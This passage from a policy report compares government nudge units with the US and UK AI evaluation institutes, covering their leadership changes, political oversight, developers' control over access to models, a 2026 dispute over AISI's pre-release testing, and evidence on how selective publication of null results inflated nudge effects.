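The events of 2017 and 2025 suggest that placing a team in an ordinary agency protects it from being forgotten, but protects it much less from an administration that is actively looking for things to close.

### Whom David Halpern was speaking for

By 2020 BIT had been a company for six years, but the Cabinet Office still owned part of it. David Halpern ran BIT and was also the government's national adviser on "What Works", its programme for using evidence in policy. When the coronavirus arrived, he attended SAGE, the group of scientists advising ministers on the emergency.

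On 11 March 2020, twelve days before the first national lockdown, Halpern told the BBC that a point would probably come when "you'll want to cocoon" the people most at risk. He said the rest of the population would have achieved herd immunity by the time they emerged. Ministers soon insisted that herd immunity was not their policy.

In the same week England's Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, warned that if restrictions started too early, people would tire of them just when they mattered most. The idea became known as "behavioural fatigue", and many critics assumed it had come from the nudge unit. On 16 March a group of behavioural scientists published an open letter that more than 600 people eventually signed. They were not convinced that scientists knew enough to base a high-risk strategy on behavioural fatigue, or that it applied in such exceptional circumstances. They asked the government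 to share its evidence, or to reconsider if it had none. They also argued that carrying on as normal would make the threat seem less urgent, and so weaken the habits the government was already asking for, such as handwashing.

The origin of the idea remained disputed. Psychologists on the government's behavioural advisory group later said it had not come from them, and Halpern's remarks to the BBC about cocooning don't show that it came from BIT either.

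Halpern spoke freely, which was part of the difficulty and makes the episode a poor example of a government silencing its experts. He was a company's chief executive, a government adviser and a participant in SAGE, and viewers could not tell in which role he was giving the forecast. If he was speaking for the government, he had disclosed a policy that ministers then denied having. If he was speaking for BIT, a company that earned much of its income from public bodies was giving the public its own view of national strategy in a crisis.

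Because the government owned part of BIT, it could not easily persuade people that it had nothing to do with Halpern, even if it disowned what he said. Part-ownership also meant that BIT took some of the blame for a decision that was the responsibility of ministers. A spin-out like this may be freer to speak than a team inside a ministry, but the public will still take its statements as the government's while the government owns a share and the spin-out's head holds an official post.

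### Three heads in four months

The American AI centre is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department. Formally, its position is much like that of OES, in a technical agency at some distance from the president.

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that the centre had ousted Burns after four days in the job, and that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic (Khanna, 2026). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, citing sources who said that Burns was still going through the joining process when the department settled on someone else. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different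 direction.

Accounts disagree about whether Burns ever started the job. According to MeriTalk, the *Washington Post* reported that he had to leave after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. If so, the White House could veto the Commerce Department's appointment, and did so because of the candidate's connection with one developer.

It is reasonable to be cautious about hiring people straight from a company they will have to test. But a rule against hiring them would be hard to follow, since few people outside the developers know how to evaluate the most advanced models, and AISI recruited several of its leaders from developers. The rule would also have to apply equally to every developer. Burns had worked for OpenAI too, and none of these accounts mentions an objection to that. A centre that turns away the former staff of one developer will find it harder to persuade people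 that its tests of that developer are fair, even if the tests are fair.

Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and was advising Commerce's deputy secretary. He resigned in July, three months later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the departure abrupt, but a department official said in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) that everyone had understood from the start that Fall was an interim appointment. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director and was already looking at candidates for the permanent post. Commerce officials expected to fill it within weeks, but it was still open in November.

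If Fall was always meant to be temporary, his resignation is little evidence of political pressure. But the centre would then have had no permanent head since April, apart from Burns's few days. A vacancy like this weakens an organisation even if nobody attacks it, because an acting director with another full-time job has less time to argue for the centre's budget or resist a request from the White House. SBST and OES had problems too, but the SBST described in Obama's order at least had a chair whom everyone could identify.

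### Closer to the White House

While the centre was changing directors, its chain of command was also changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an October report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. There they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy chief, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns joined and left.

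In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both stories rely on unnamed sources, and they may describe different stages of the same plan. But both describe closer ties between the centre and the White House, and they had different sources, as the other story cited a White House official and a Commerce official.

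The Associated Press reported that some critics feared that this could let the White House politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that the centre's findings might be softened or buried to please the technology industry. Others thought that being nearer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Some history supports the hopeful view. BIT owed much of its early influence to its closeness to Cameron, and SBST used its White House connection in a similar way. A small centre with no permanent director could benefit from a sponsor, and developers would probably respond faster to Kratsios's office than to an acting head at NIST.

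Both views can be true, because being close to politicians helps get a report read but also gives those politicians the chance to stop it. BIT's sponsors had little reason to do so, because its findings mostly flattered them. A finding that a leading American model is dangerous could embarrass a White House that wants American companies to win, so it would have a stronger motive to interfere than BIT's sponsors had with trials of tax letters.

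Events so far favour the critics. The White House reportedly vetoed a director and the centre stopped publishing its evaluations, while more money was still only a hope in November. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Cairncross among the officials who ordered the halt to publication, but The Standing is a small tracker and its account needs confirmation from a stronger source.

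An informal arrangement also makes it harder to see who controls a unit. Executive Order 13707 publicly set out who chaired SBST and what it was supposed to do. If CAISI's staff answer to NIST on paper but to the White House in practice, Congress will have trouble finding out who decided to change or delay a piece of work, because the Commerce Department can deny giving the order and the White House can deny running the centre.

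The arrangement also ties the centre to particular people. In November, less than six weeks after the report that the centre's officials would answer to Cairncross, the administration replaced him with the Pentagon's chief information officer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). His successor may be a better or worse sponsor, but staff who had spent the autumn getting to know Cairncross have to start again. CAISSI could lose a sponsor at any point in a presidency, whereas SBST lost its sponsors all at once when a presidency ended.

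The centre's latest name is weaker evidence of interference than it may look, because Trump's "super intelligence" order covered the whole executive branch and nobody had singled out the centre. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) uses internal documents and recordings to show that NASA's leaders were hurrying to change the agency's communications and digital systems, and that this concerned some employees. The June 2025 change, which removed "safety" from the centre's name, is a better guide to what politicians wanted from it, because Lutnick chose that name for this one organisation.

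The new vocabulary has nonetheless reached the centre's technical work. The draft guidance on uplift appeared on 24 November as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Researchers abroad will not immediately recognise "SI-driven uplift" as what everyone else calls AI uplift. But the centre was still issuing scientific guidance under NIST's name more than a month after the reported plan to move its senior officials, so the White House had not absorbed the whole organisation by then.

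### AISI moves to the centre of government

AISI has had steadier leadership but no stronger legal basis. No Act of Parliament created it, and it has been part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for most of its existence. In July 2025 the government was asked in Parliament whether it planned to give AISI statutory powers. Its reply (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*) began with its general view that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point where people use them.

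A statute for AISI would matter as much for its position within government as for its powers over companies, which are what people usually discuss. Because no Act gives the institute its functions, ministers can rename it, move it or close it without asking Parliament.

Ministers have already done the first two. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state, announced in a speech at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter dated ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He presented this as a description of what the institute already did. Even so, it was a minister who told Parliament what the institute's focus was, and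 he did so after announcing the change at the conference.

In July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office took over responsibility for AISI, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) placed the institute more specifically under the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also includes 10 Downing Street.

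The transfer may not have taken effect as soon as it was announced. At the end of November, the page of AISI's website that carried its two directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still described the institute as part of DSIT, though the page may have been out of date. The institute's funding is a more serious concern, because the money to 2029–30 was in the budget of a department that the government was dismantling. A new department with other priorities might not keep to that plan.

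AISI has therefore moved in the same direction as CAISSI, towards the head of government and away from a technical ministry. Both are now nearer to SBST's position than to OES's. But what ended SBST is largely absent in Britain, where most people who work at the centre of government are permanent civil servants and stay when the prime minister leaves. AISI has already served under Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Burnham. Burnham told MPs that Sunak deserved credit for setting it up, so he is unlikely to close it just because a rival created it.

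The risk for AISI comes more from the bodies around it, because under the new arrangement the government still both promotes AI and pays for its testers. AISI sits in the prime minister's office alongside an AI Taskforce meant to unlock growth and get public services to adopt AI. The taskforce's chair, Patrick Vallance, a former Chief Scientific Adviser, reports directly to the prime minister. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the taskforce and attends Cabinet. The government's announcement describes the taskforce's purpose at length but includes only one sentence about AISI.

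AISI's senior people have also held political advisory jobs. Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She stepped back from both roles for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan thanked her for building up the institute, and also for securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing "AI Growth Zones" across the UK.

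This overlap gave AISI an advantage that most evaluators lack, since one of its leaders could talk directly to the prime minister. But it also confused roles, as Halpern's posts had in 2020. If Leung said that a model was safe enough, a listener could reasonably wonder whether this was AISI's finding or the view of someone who was also trying to attract data centres. That doubt can arise even if nobody acts improperly. A rule against holding both jobs would remove it, but would also reduce AISI's access to the prime minister.

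The letter from AISI's directors shows how the arrangement works when everyone agrees. It reached Burnham on 29 November, and the next day he read parts of it to a committee of MPs (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors had told him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but stressed that they were highly uncertain. Burnham said he would publish the letter that afternoon, and Downing Street did. Few small government teams have had a prime minister read from their warning in public and release it so quickly.

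The letter also suited Burnham, who was preparing for Britain's presidency of the G20 and had said in September that AI would top the agenda. He told the committee that he had taken considerable advice before speaking, and he used the occasion to launch four principles for AI. One was independent verification, by which he meant experts who could check whether developers were managing risks properly. He was asking for independence from the companies, and the principle did not cover independence from ministers.

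A harder case would be a letter warning that one of the government's own projects was unsafe, such as a model the AI Taskforce wanted to use in hospitals or benefit offices. The same office would receive the letter and decide whether to publish it, and AISI would have no statutory right to publish it over the prime minister's objection.

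## Dependence on the organisations that grant access

Nudge units and most AI evaluation bodies can work only if other organisations give them access, so they have to offer those organisations something in return. HMRC let BIT alter its letters and check its payment records, and got earlier tax payments and a share of the credit. A developer that lets AISI test a new model gets a list of flaws to fix before criminals find them. The developer can also tell customers and ministers that government experts have examined the model, which is useful even if they found problems.

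Hosts can usually stop cooperating and carry on with their work. HMRC would have gone on collecting tax without BIT, and a developer can release a model that no government has tested. BIT without a willing department, or AISI without a model, would have much less to do. This imbalance gives evaluators a reason to be agreeable, though it doesn't show that they have acted on it.

### How a host can shape the work

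OES publishes the steps it follows, and the host agency has some control over most of them. OES first discusses with agency staff which questions matter most. It then checks that the project is feasible and could affect a priority set out in agency documents such as the strategic plan and the budget request to Congress. This process makes the results more likely to be used, but it also makes OES unlikely to start from a question the agency would rather avoid.

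The agency's records also limit what a unit can measure. OES generally relies on data the agency already records, because collecting new data costs too much, takes too long and may need extensive approval. HMRC's records could show who paid after a reminder, for example, but not who borrowed money to do it. BIT's staff have described a related problem in education, where many trials measure attendance, which schools already record, in the reasonable hope that better attendance leads to better grades. But a nudge might raise attendance without improving grades.

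The host agency has less influence once the data arrive. OES commits to a detailed analysis plan before working with the data, and the colleague who redoes the analysis hasn't seen the first set of results. But these checks can't reveal whether the agency steered OES towards an easier question at the start.

A developer can influence a test of its model at similar points.

| Stage | Host agency in an OES evaluation | Developer in a voluntary AI evaluation |
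|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to take part | Can decline to sign an agreement | Can release the model without offering it for testing |
| Choosing the question | Helps to decide what OES will study | Can grant access for some kinds of test and not others |
| Supplying the material | Holds the records | Chooses which version of the model testers see, and with which safeguards |
| Setting the timetable | Can put off sending a new letter or changing a form | Can give testers a few days or several weeks |
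| Reporting | Can ask OES to reconsider its wording | Can object that a report reveals secrets |

Organisations can use some of these powers for innocent reasons. A developer may give testers only a few days because its engineers finished the model late, and an agency may put off a trial because its computer system is failing. Outsiders find it hard to tell such cases from reluctance to be tested.

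HMRC has tried a way of granting access that depends less on good relations with a particular manager. Its Datalab lists the datasets that researchers can use, invites proposals and lets successful applicants analyse anonymised records. HMRC still decides who gets access, but a researcher can return to an old trial after the officials who sponsored it have moved on.

### The allies BIT did not want to annoy

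In 2018 BIT's staff acknowledged that behavioural scientists had spent most of their effort on the public's mistakes and much less on those of officials, such as a finance officer who relies too heavily on last year's budget. They thought that criticism of government on these grounds was almost certainly correct. One reason they gave for the neglect was that people in their position may not want to challenge other officials, whom they need as allies to put their ideas into practice.

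This is unusually good evidence, because it comes from people who had the problem and had little to gain by admitting it. But it concerns the choice of subject. They did not say that anybody had softened trial results to please a department, and they described a general tendency without naming a case. By then BIT was itself paying for a project on biases within government, which suggests that it took the problem seriously, and perhaps that no department wanted to pay for such a project.

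AISI could likewise report its tests accurately but run fewer of the tests that developers would resent, and readers of its reports would have no way of noticing.

### What the agreements with developers cover

The American institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They were memorandums of understanding, which usually record what both sides intend without legally binding them. The institute would get access to major new models before and after their release, and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

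The announcement left out most of the details that determine how useful such access is, including how long testers would have, which versions of a model they would see, what they must keep confidential and whether a company could comment on a report before publication. "Pre-deployment access" can mean two days with the public version of a model or six weeks with a version that has no safeguards.

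Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (May 2026) reported new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memorandums. Being able to renegotiate is useful when models change so quickly, but it also lets either side ask for worse terms.

AISI has access agreements with the major developers too. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given AISI's testers versions of its models that would not refuse requests, prototypes of its safeguards and unpublished details of how the safeguards worked. This access, which ordinary customers would not get, lets testers look for the weakest part of a defence instead of guessing from outside.

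An evaluation body can let developers comment on a report before publication without letting them censor it. The National Audit Office checks the facts in its reports with the departments concerned before it publishes, and it is not known as a soft auditor. But the NAO has a legal right to see departments' records, so a department that loses an argument over a draft can't keep the auditors out next year. A developer that loses the same argument with AISI can refuse it further access. The danger in a voluntary agreement is therefore less the comments themselves than the developer's ability to withdraw access if AISI ignores them.

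### The White House becomes a gatekeeper

In the summer of 2026 the American government began to influence who could use new models, as well as who could test them. The Commerce Department raised concerns that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and in June it sent the company an export control directive. Anthropic revoked access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in response, but was later able to restore access.

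About two weeks after the directive, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company had made clear this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

Cooperation was still officially voluntary. An executive order that June promised a "voluntary process" for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release, and ruled out turning it into a licensing system. But *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported that, according to OpenAI executives, no such process existed yet, which left developers negotiating each launch with the White House. By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) was describing the administration as dictating which companies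 could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In August, officials met technology leaders to finalise a security review for closed models. It was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the review's details, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

These events help explain what happened to AISI in the autumn, because a company that had received an export control directive in June had good reason to agree to a polite request in September.

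### The interruption of September and October 2026

In early September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a limited set of American organisations. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute when releasing a model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some people in Britain feared the US government would become the only one to review the most advanced models.

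OpenAI was still cooperating with AISI, which tested OpenAI's new Astra model that same week. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as "critical", so it was letting AISI test even its most alarming model.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

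A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This is reasonable, since a model that is very good at finding software flaws is less dangerous after defenders have had time to fix them. But it is a weaker reason for excluding AISI, which belongs to a close ally and wanted to test the models, not release them. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, said in October that the developers' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, excluding AISI would have removed only a small part of the risk of theft.

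The official also said that reviewing models first had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The request may therefore have predated the news of it, which would explain why Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. But it would then be hard to explain why AISI tested Astra in the same week. Perhaps officials treated the two companies differently, or OpenAI had shared its model before anyone asked it not to.

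Politico judged that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the White House, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on governments that same month to "pace the frontier". OpenAI's response is less clear. The company declined to comment, and although Kelly reported that AISI would not get to test either company's latest models, the reports give firmer evidence of what the White House asked of OpenAI than of what OpenAI did.

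The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, and Reuters relayed the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Reuters received no immediate response from either company or from Trump's representatives. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the Telegraph attributed the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister. It also says that AISI regained access to Google DeepMind's unreleased models, although the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

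The 17-day gap is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's models, at about five weeks if it began with the release of Mythos 5.1. Even 17 days is a long time for pre-deployment evaluation, because three new models had already launched by the time the news was reported. AISI could test those models later, but not in time to find flaws before their public release.

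AISI regained access because a minister asked the right people, and no rule prevents the White House from requesting another delay. Reuters interpreted the reversal as a sign that the American attitude to international safety work had softened. Another possible explanation is that American agencies had finished their own tests, in which case the White House had got what it wanted and AISI could face the same delay with the next major model.

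### Has dependence softened the findings?

None of the reporting on the September dispute includes good evidence that a developer had softened a finding, such as a leaked draft containing a paragraph that the published version lacks, or a former tester's account of what a manager took out. So far, the case rests mainly on the developer's opportunity to influence AISI, which always needs access to the developer's next model.

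There is slightly more evidence of softness in how officials talk. When Anthropic left AISI out of the Mythos 5.1 release, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", which was a mild way to describe being bypassed. A month later Irving, who no longer had to keep developers friendly, was much blunter about their security. But press offices are usually mild, and people often speak more freely after they leave a job, whether or not their employer depended on the companies they discuss.

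Ministers were less careful. The day after the news that AISI had regained its access, Narayan was due to give a speech saying that developers had to improve their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. This suggests that Britain had not promised to keep quiet in return for access. However, the law Narayan planned to tighten mainly affected companies that run critical infrastructure, which would have to report AI-related security breaches, and it would not have forced developers to show AISI anything.

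The interruption also weakens the simplest version of the theory, in which developers punish a harsh evaluator by withholding their next model. The White House reportedly made its request because it wanted Americans to test first. Nobody linked the request to anything AISI had found, so a gentler report on an earlier Anthropic model would not have helped. The episode did give AISI a reason to worry about offending the White House as well as the developers. AISI might now find it more awkward to report that an American safeguard had failed after American officials approved it than to report a failure that embarrassed only the company.

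AISI can test open-weight models without permission, so comparing its reports on open and closed models could help show whether it softens the latter. If its reports on closed models were consistently milder about similarly serious flaws, dependence would be a plausible cause. However, the developer of a closed model can fix a flaw before release, so a milder report may describe a safer product. Outside evaluators could also test the same closed model and compare their results with AISI's, although companies that sell evaluations have an incentive to please their own clients.

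None of these checks would detect the problem that BIT's staff described, because an evaluator that avoids an unwelcome subject produces no report to compare. Before it sees a model, an institute could publish a list of the risks it plans to test, much as OES fixes its analysis plan before it works with the data. This would partly address the problem, because readers could see which tests were missing and ask why.

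### What a legal right of access would change

Some people defend voluntary access because they think it brings better cooperation. A developer that chooses to take part may lend its engineers, explain how its safeguards work and reveal weaknesses the testers would not have known to ask about. If it received a legal demand instead, the same company might let its lawyers respond and hand over only what was specified. The prototypes and unpublished details that OpenAI gave AISI support this argument, since no British law required the company to share them.

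But it doesn't follow that OpenAI would have shared less under a law. Developers may be generous partly because they hope to make legislation unnecessary, so the possibility of being compelled may explain some of what they share. Goodwill is also least reliable when it matters most, such as when a company is rushing a release or has found something it would rather not discuss.

The European Union's AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, compel developers of general-purpose models to provide documents and other information. The office can also evaluate a model if the documents don't show whether the developer is obeying the law, or if it needs to investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint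 independent experts to do the evaluation. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even this law leaves room for negotiation. Before demanding information or access, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and it must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model. A sensible official would probably still phone the developer first, as AISI does, but the developer would know what could follow if it refused.

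The Commission could enforce these rules on developers only from 2 August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether compulsion produces better evaluations or just more paperwork. A legal right to inspect a model is also of limited use to an office without the staff to test it properly, and AISI has spent three years recruiting such staff.

The law would not necessarily have helped in September either. It applies to models that developers place on the EU market, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the AI Office would probably have had no better claim to it than AISI did. The office would be in a much stronger position with a model on sale in Europe, because a developer asked by the White House to keep European testers out could reply that it had a legal duty to let them in. But if the US government imposed export controls instead, the developer might have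 to break either US or EU law, or withdraw the model from the European market.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that giving AISI powers of compulsion would require legislation. They recommend that it do more work that doesn't depend on early access to models, including research on ways to verify what AI agents have done. This would make AISI less vulnerable to another refusal, but it would not replace early access. A British law modelled on the EU's could make giving AISI access a condition of selling a model in Britain. It would put the most pressure on companies that depend on British customers, and the least on a developer whose newest model was, like Mythos 5.1, available only to Americans.

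## What nudge units did with null results

A department that can't change the result of a trial may still prefer to keep it private. Null results are the easiest to leave unpublished, because they give ministers nothing to announce and few people will ask about a letter that made no difference. But if a nudge unit publishes only its successes, officials elsewhere will expect too much from nudges and may spend time on ideas that have already failed.

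### An audit of every trial

The best evidence on how often nudges fail comes from two American teams that opened all their records to researchers. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected every trial that OES and BIT's North American office ran between 2015, when both teams started, and July 2019. OES worked with federal agencies, and BIT North America mostly with city governments. Together they ran 165 trials on almost 37 million people, and 87% of the trials had never appeared in an academic paper.

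The researchers left out trials that were hard to compare, such as those that had no clear control group, paid people, or measured something other than a yes-or-no outcome. This left 126 trials of 241 nudges, covering more than 23 million people. In one trial, members of the armed forces got a simpler, more personal email about re-enrolling in a savings plan. In another, a city sent postcards encouraging people to fix up their homes to meet local regulations. For comparison, the researchers applied the same restrictions to the trials in two earlier reviews of published research, which left 26 trials.

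| | Two nudge units | Academic journals |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 126 | 26 |
| Nudges tested | 241 | 74 |
| People | 23.5 million | 505,337 |
| Median number of people receiving each nudge | 10,006 | 484 |
| Average effect (percentage points) | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Median effect (percentage points) | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| Nudges with a significant positive effect | 48% | 54% |
| Nudges with no statistically clear effect | 46% | 46% |
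| Nudges with a significant negative effect | 5% | 0% |

In the units' trials, an average of 17.3% of the control group did what the government wanted, such as paying a bill or getting a vaccination, so a gain of 1.4 percentage points was an increase of 8%. In the journal trials, the control group's average was 26%, and a gain of 8.7 points was an increase of a third. A few large successes, including reminders about sewer bills, raised the units' average gain, but half of their nudges had an effect of half a point or less. Some had negative effects, including one city's redesign of a website to attract applications to a city board.

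In the counts of positive, null and negative results in DellaVigna and Linos's *Supplement to “RCTs to Scale”* (2022), null results make up 46% of the total for both journal and nudge-unit trials. A preference for publishing successful trials need not lower the journal share, because a journal trial typically tests several nudges at once and one success is enough to make a paper. Researchers who try three messages and find that one works will also report the two that failed.

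Papers in which no nudge had a significant effect are much rarer. There were only three among the 26, and two of those emphasised a significant result for a subgroup or a different outcome. By convention, a result is significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 times its standard error (roughly how far chance typically moves an estimate from the truth). The best result was within one standard error above this threshold in nine papers, but within one standard error below it in only two. There was no such jump at the threshold in the units' trials.

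### How missing nulls inflate an average

To see how much damage this can do, suppose that a nudge really raises payment by 1.4 points, and that many research teams test it in small trials with a standard error of 2.8 points. That standard error is realistic, because the average journal trial could reliably detect only effects of about 8.2 points or more, which implies a standard error of about 2.9.

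An estimate has to reach about 5.5 points (1.96 × 2.8) to count as significant. Since the true effect is only 1.4 points, a trial reaches that threshold only if chance adds at least 4.1 points, or 1.46 standard errors, which happens about 7% of the time. The significant estimates average about 6.7 points, nearly five times the true effect. Even if every team calculated its results correctly and reported them honestly, anyone who reads only the significant ones will greatly overestimate the effect.

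Journals publish some null results, but DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial with no significant result is about a tenth as likely to be published as a trial with one. At that rate, 1,000 of these imaginary trials would produce about 72 published successes, averaging 6.7 points, and about 93 other published results, averaging 1.0. The average across all the published results would be 3.5 points, two and a half times the true figure.

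The researchers ran a more realistic simulation, in which nudges varied in strength and trials tested several at once. When they simulated testing the units' nudges in trials as small as those in the journals, then dropped most of the null results, the average effect rose from 1.4 points to 3.35. When they kept the units' large trials but still dropped null results, it rose only to 2.4. Small trials alone didn't change the average, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out when all the results are released.

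Large trials help because chance affects their results less. A typical unit trial had a standard error of about 0.3 points, so it would almost always detect an effect of 1.4 points, and its estimate could not be much too high. By the same arithmetic, any small experiment, including an uplift study that gives an AI model to a few dozen novices, is more likely to miss a real effect or to overestimate one it detects.

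### How much of the gap comes from journals

DellaVigna and Linos estimate that correcting for selective publication would lower the average effect in the journal trials from 8.7 points to 3.9. In their main model, selective publication accounts for 66% of the gap between journals and nudge units. The share is 77% in versions that also allow for differences between the nudges, and they summarize it as about 70%.

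Most of the rest comes from the kinds of nudge each group tested. Academics delivered more than a quarter of the journal nudges in person, which tends to have a larger effect. The units delivered fewer than 1% of theirs that way and relied mostly on letters, postcards and emails. Having academics on the team did not seem to matter, since OES trials with university researchers had an average effect of 1.0 points, the same as OES trials as a whole.

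The 70% figure is very uncertain, although the direction of the bias is much better established. The estimate is 66%, with a standard error of 26 percentage points, so the data are compatible with selective publication explaining a small part of the gap or all of it. An earlier version of the study, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), said selective publication could account for the full difference. Because the study has only 26 journal papers, a modest change in the model can shift the estimate substantially.

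The study shows that the missing null results were mainly academic ones, which researchers never wrote up or journals never published. It does not show that government nudge units hid their failures. OES and BIT North America had recorded every trial whatever the result, and without those records nobody could have made the comparison.

The units' staff and partners were also selective when they wrote for academic journals. The researchers found papers on only 16 of the 126 trials, and significant results were over-represented among them about as much as in the wider literature. Because the trials were large, this selection did little to distort the average effect, which was 1.0 points in the 16, slightly below the figure for all 126. The people running these trials were probably no more eager than other academics to write up a null result, but the null results were still available in their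 employers' records.

Evidence from only two units warrants caution. Both agreed to open their files, which a unit with something to hide would be less likely to do. Elizabeth Linos had written or co-written every academic paper that the study lists from BIT North America's trials, so she knew the team well. Outsiders can check the OES data because OES has published a report on every trial, but they depend more on the researchers for the BIT data.

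Still, the units' staff seem to have learned from seeing their own failures. Before releasing their results, DellaVigna and Linos asked people to guess the average effect in the nudge unit trials, which was 1.4 percentage points. The median academic guessed 4.0, while the median nudge unit practitioner guessed 1.95. An official who had read only the journals would probably have overestimated the effect as the academics did. This could do harm, because someone who expects a letter to solve a problem has less reason to support a tax or a new law.

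### Why the American units kept their null results

The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *OES Evaluation Policy* describes six "gates" that each evaluation must pass. After the feasibility check, the whole team comments on the design, and a colleague from outside the project checks the code that will assign people at random.

The third gate, an analysis plan fixed in advance, does the most to protect null results. OES posts the plan on its website. If the plan defines success as payment within 30 days, the team can't quietly switch to 60 days because the later figure looks better. Without a plan, an analyst who tries enough outcomes, subgroups and time limits will usually find a statistically significant result, and may sincerely believe the trial was designed to test for it.

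At the fourth gate, the analyst presents the first results to the full team, which looks for errors and other explanations. A second analyst then reanalyzes the data independently, writing new code from only the raw data and the plan, as OES explains in its account of its methods. The two analysts settle any differences before the results become final. The reanalysis catches mistakes that the first analyst didn't want to find, since people tend to check their code harder when the results disappoint them. At the last gate, the team checks that its materials are complete and properly archived, and publishes a report.

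OES also publicly records every evaluation it starts and commits in its policy to publicising all its findings, "including null results". It controls the release of results, so an agency that agrees to a trial can't later suppress them. If a report never appears, readers can still tell from the public record that there should have been one.

*Unexpected and Null Results Can Help Build Federal Evaluation Plans*, a guide for agencies from the Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES), reports that about a third of OES's completed evaluations have had null results. The audit's figure is higher, at 46%, probably because it counts individual nudges from two units, and an evaluation of several nudges can succeed if one of them works.

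The guide tells nervous officials that a null result is not a disaster. It suggests checking first whether the trial was large enough, and then whether the agency made the change as planned. If a single letter did nothing, the agency might test something stronger. The advice is sensible, but it also gives managers plenty of reasons to dismiss an unwelcome result, since almost any of them can claim that staff didn't carry out the idea properly.

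The guide's best answer to this is for agencies to decide beforehand what size of effect would matter and what they will do for each possible result. Suppose an agency decides that a new letter must raise the payment rate by at least one percentage point to be worth the trouble. If a large trial then puts the effect somewhere between minus 0.3 and plus 0.3 points, the agency has learned the letter isn't worth the trouble, even though it hasn't proved the effect is exactly zero.

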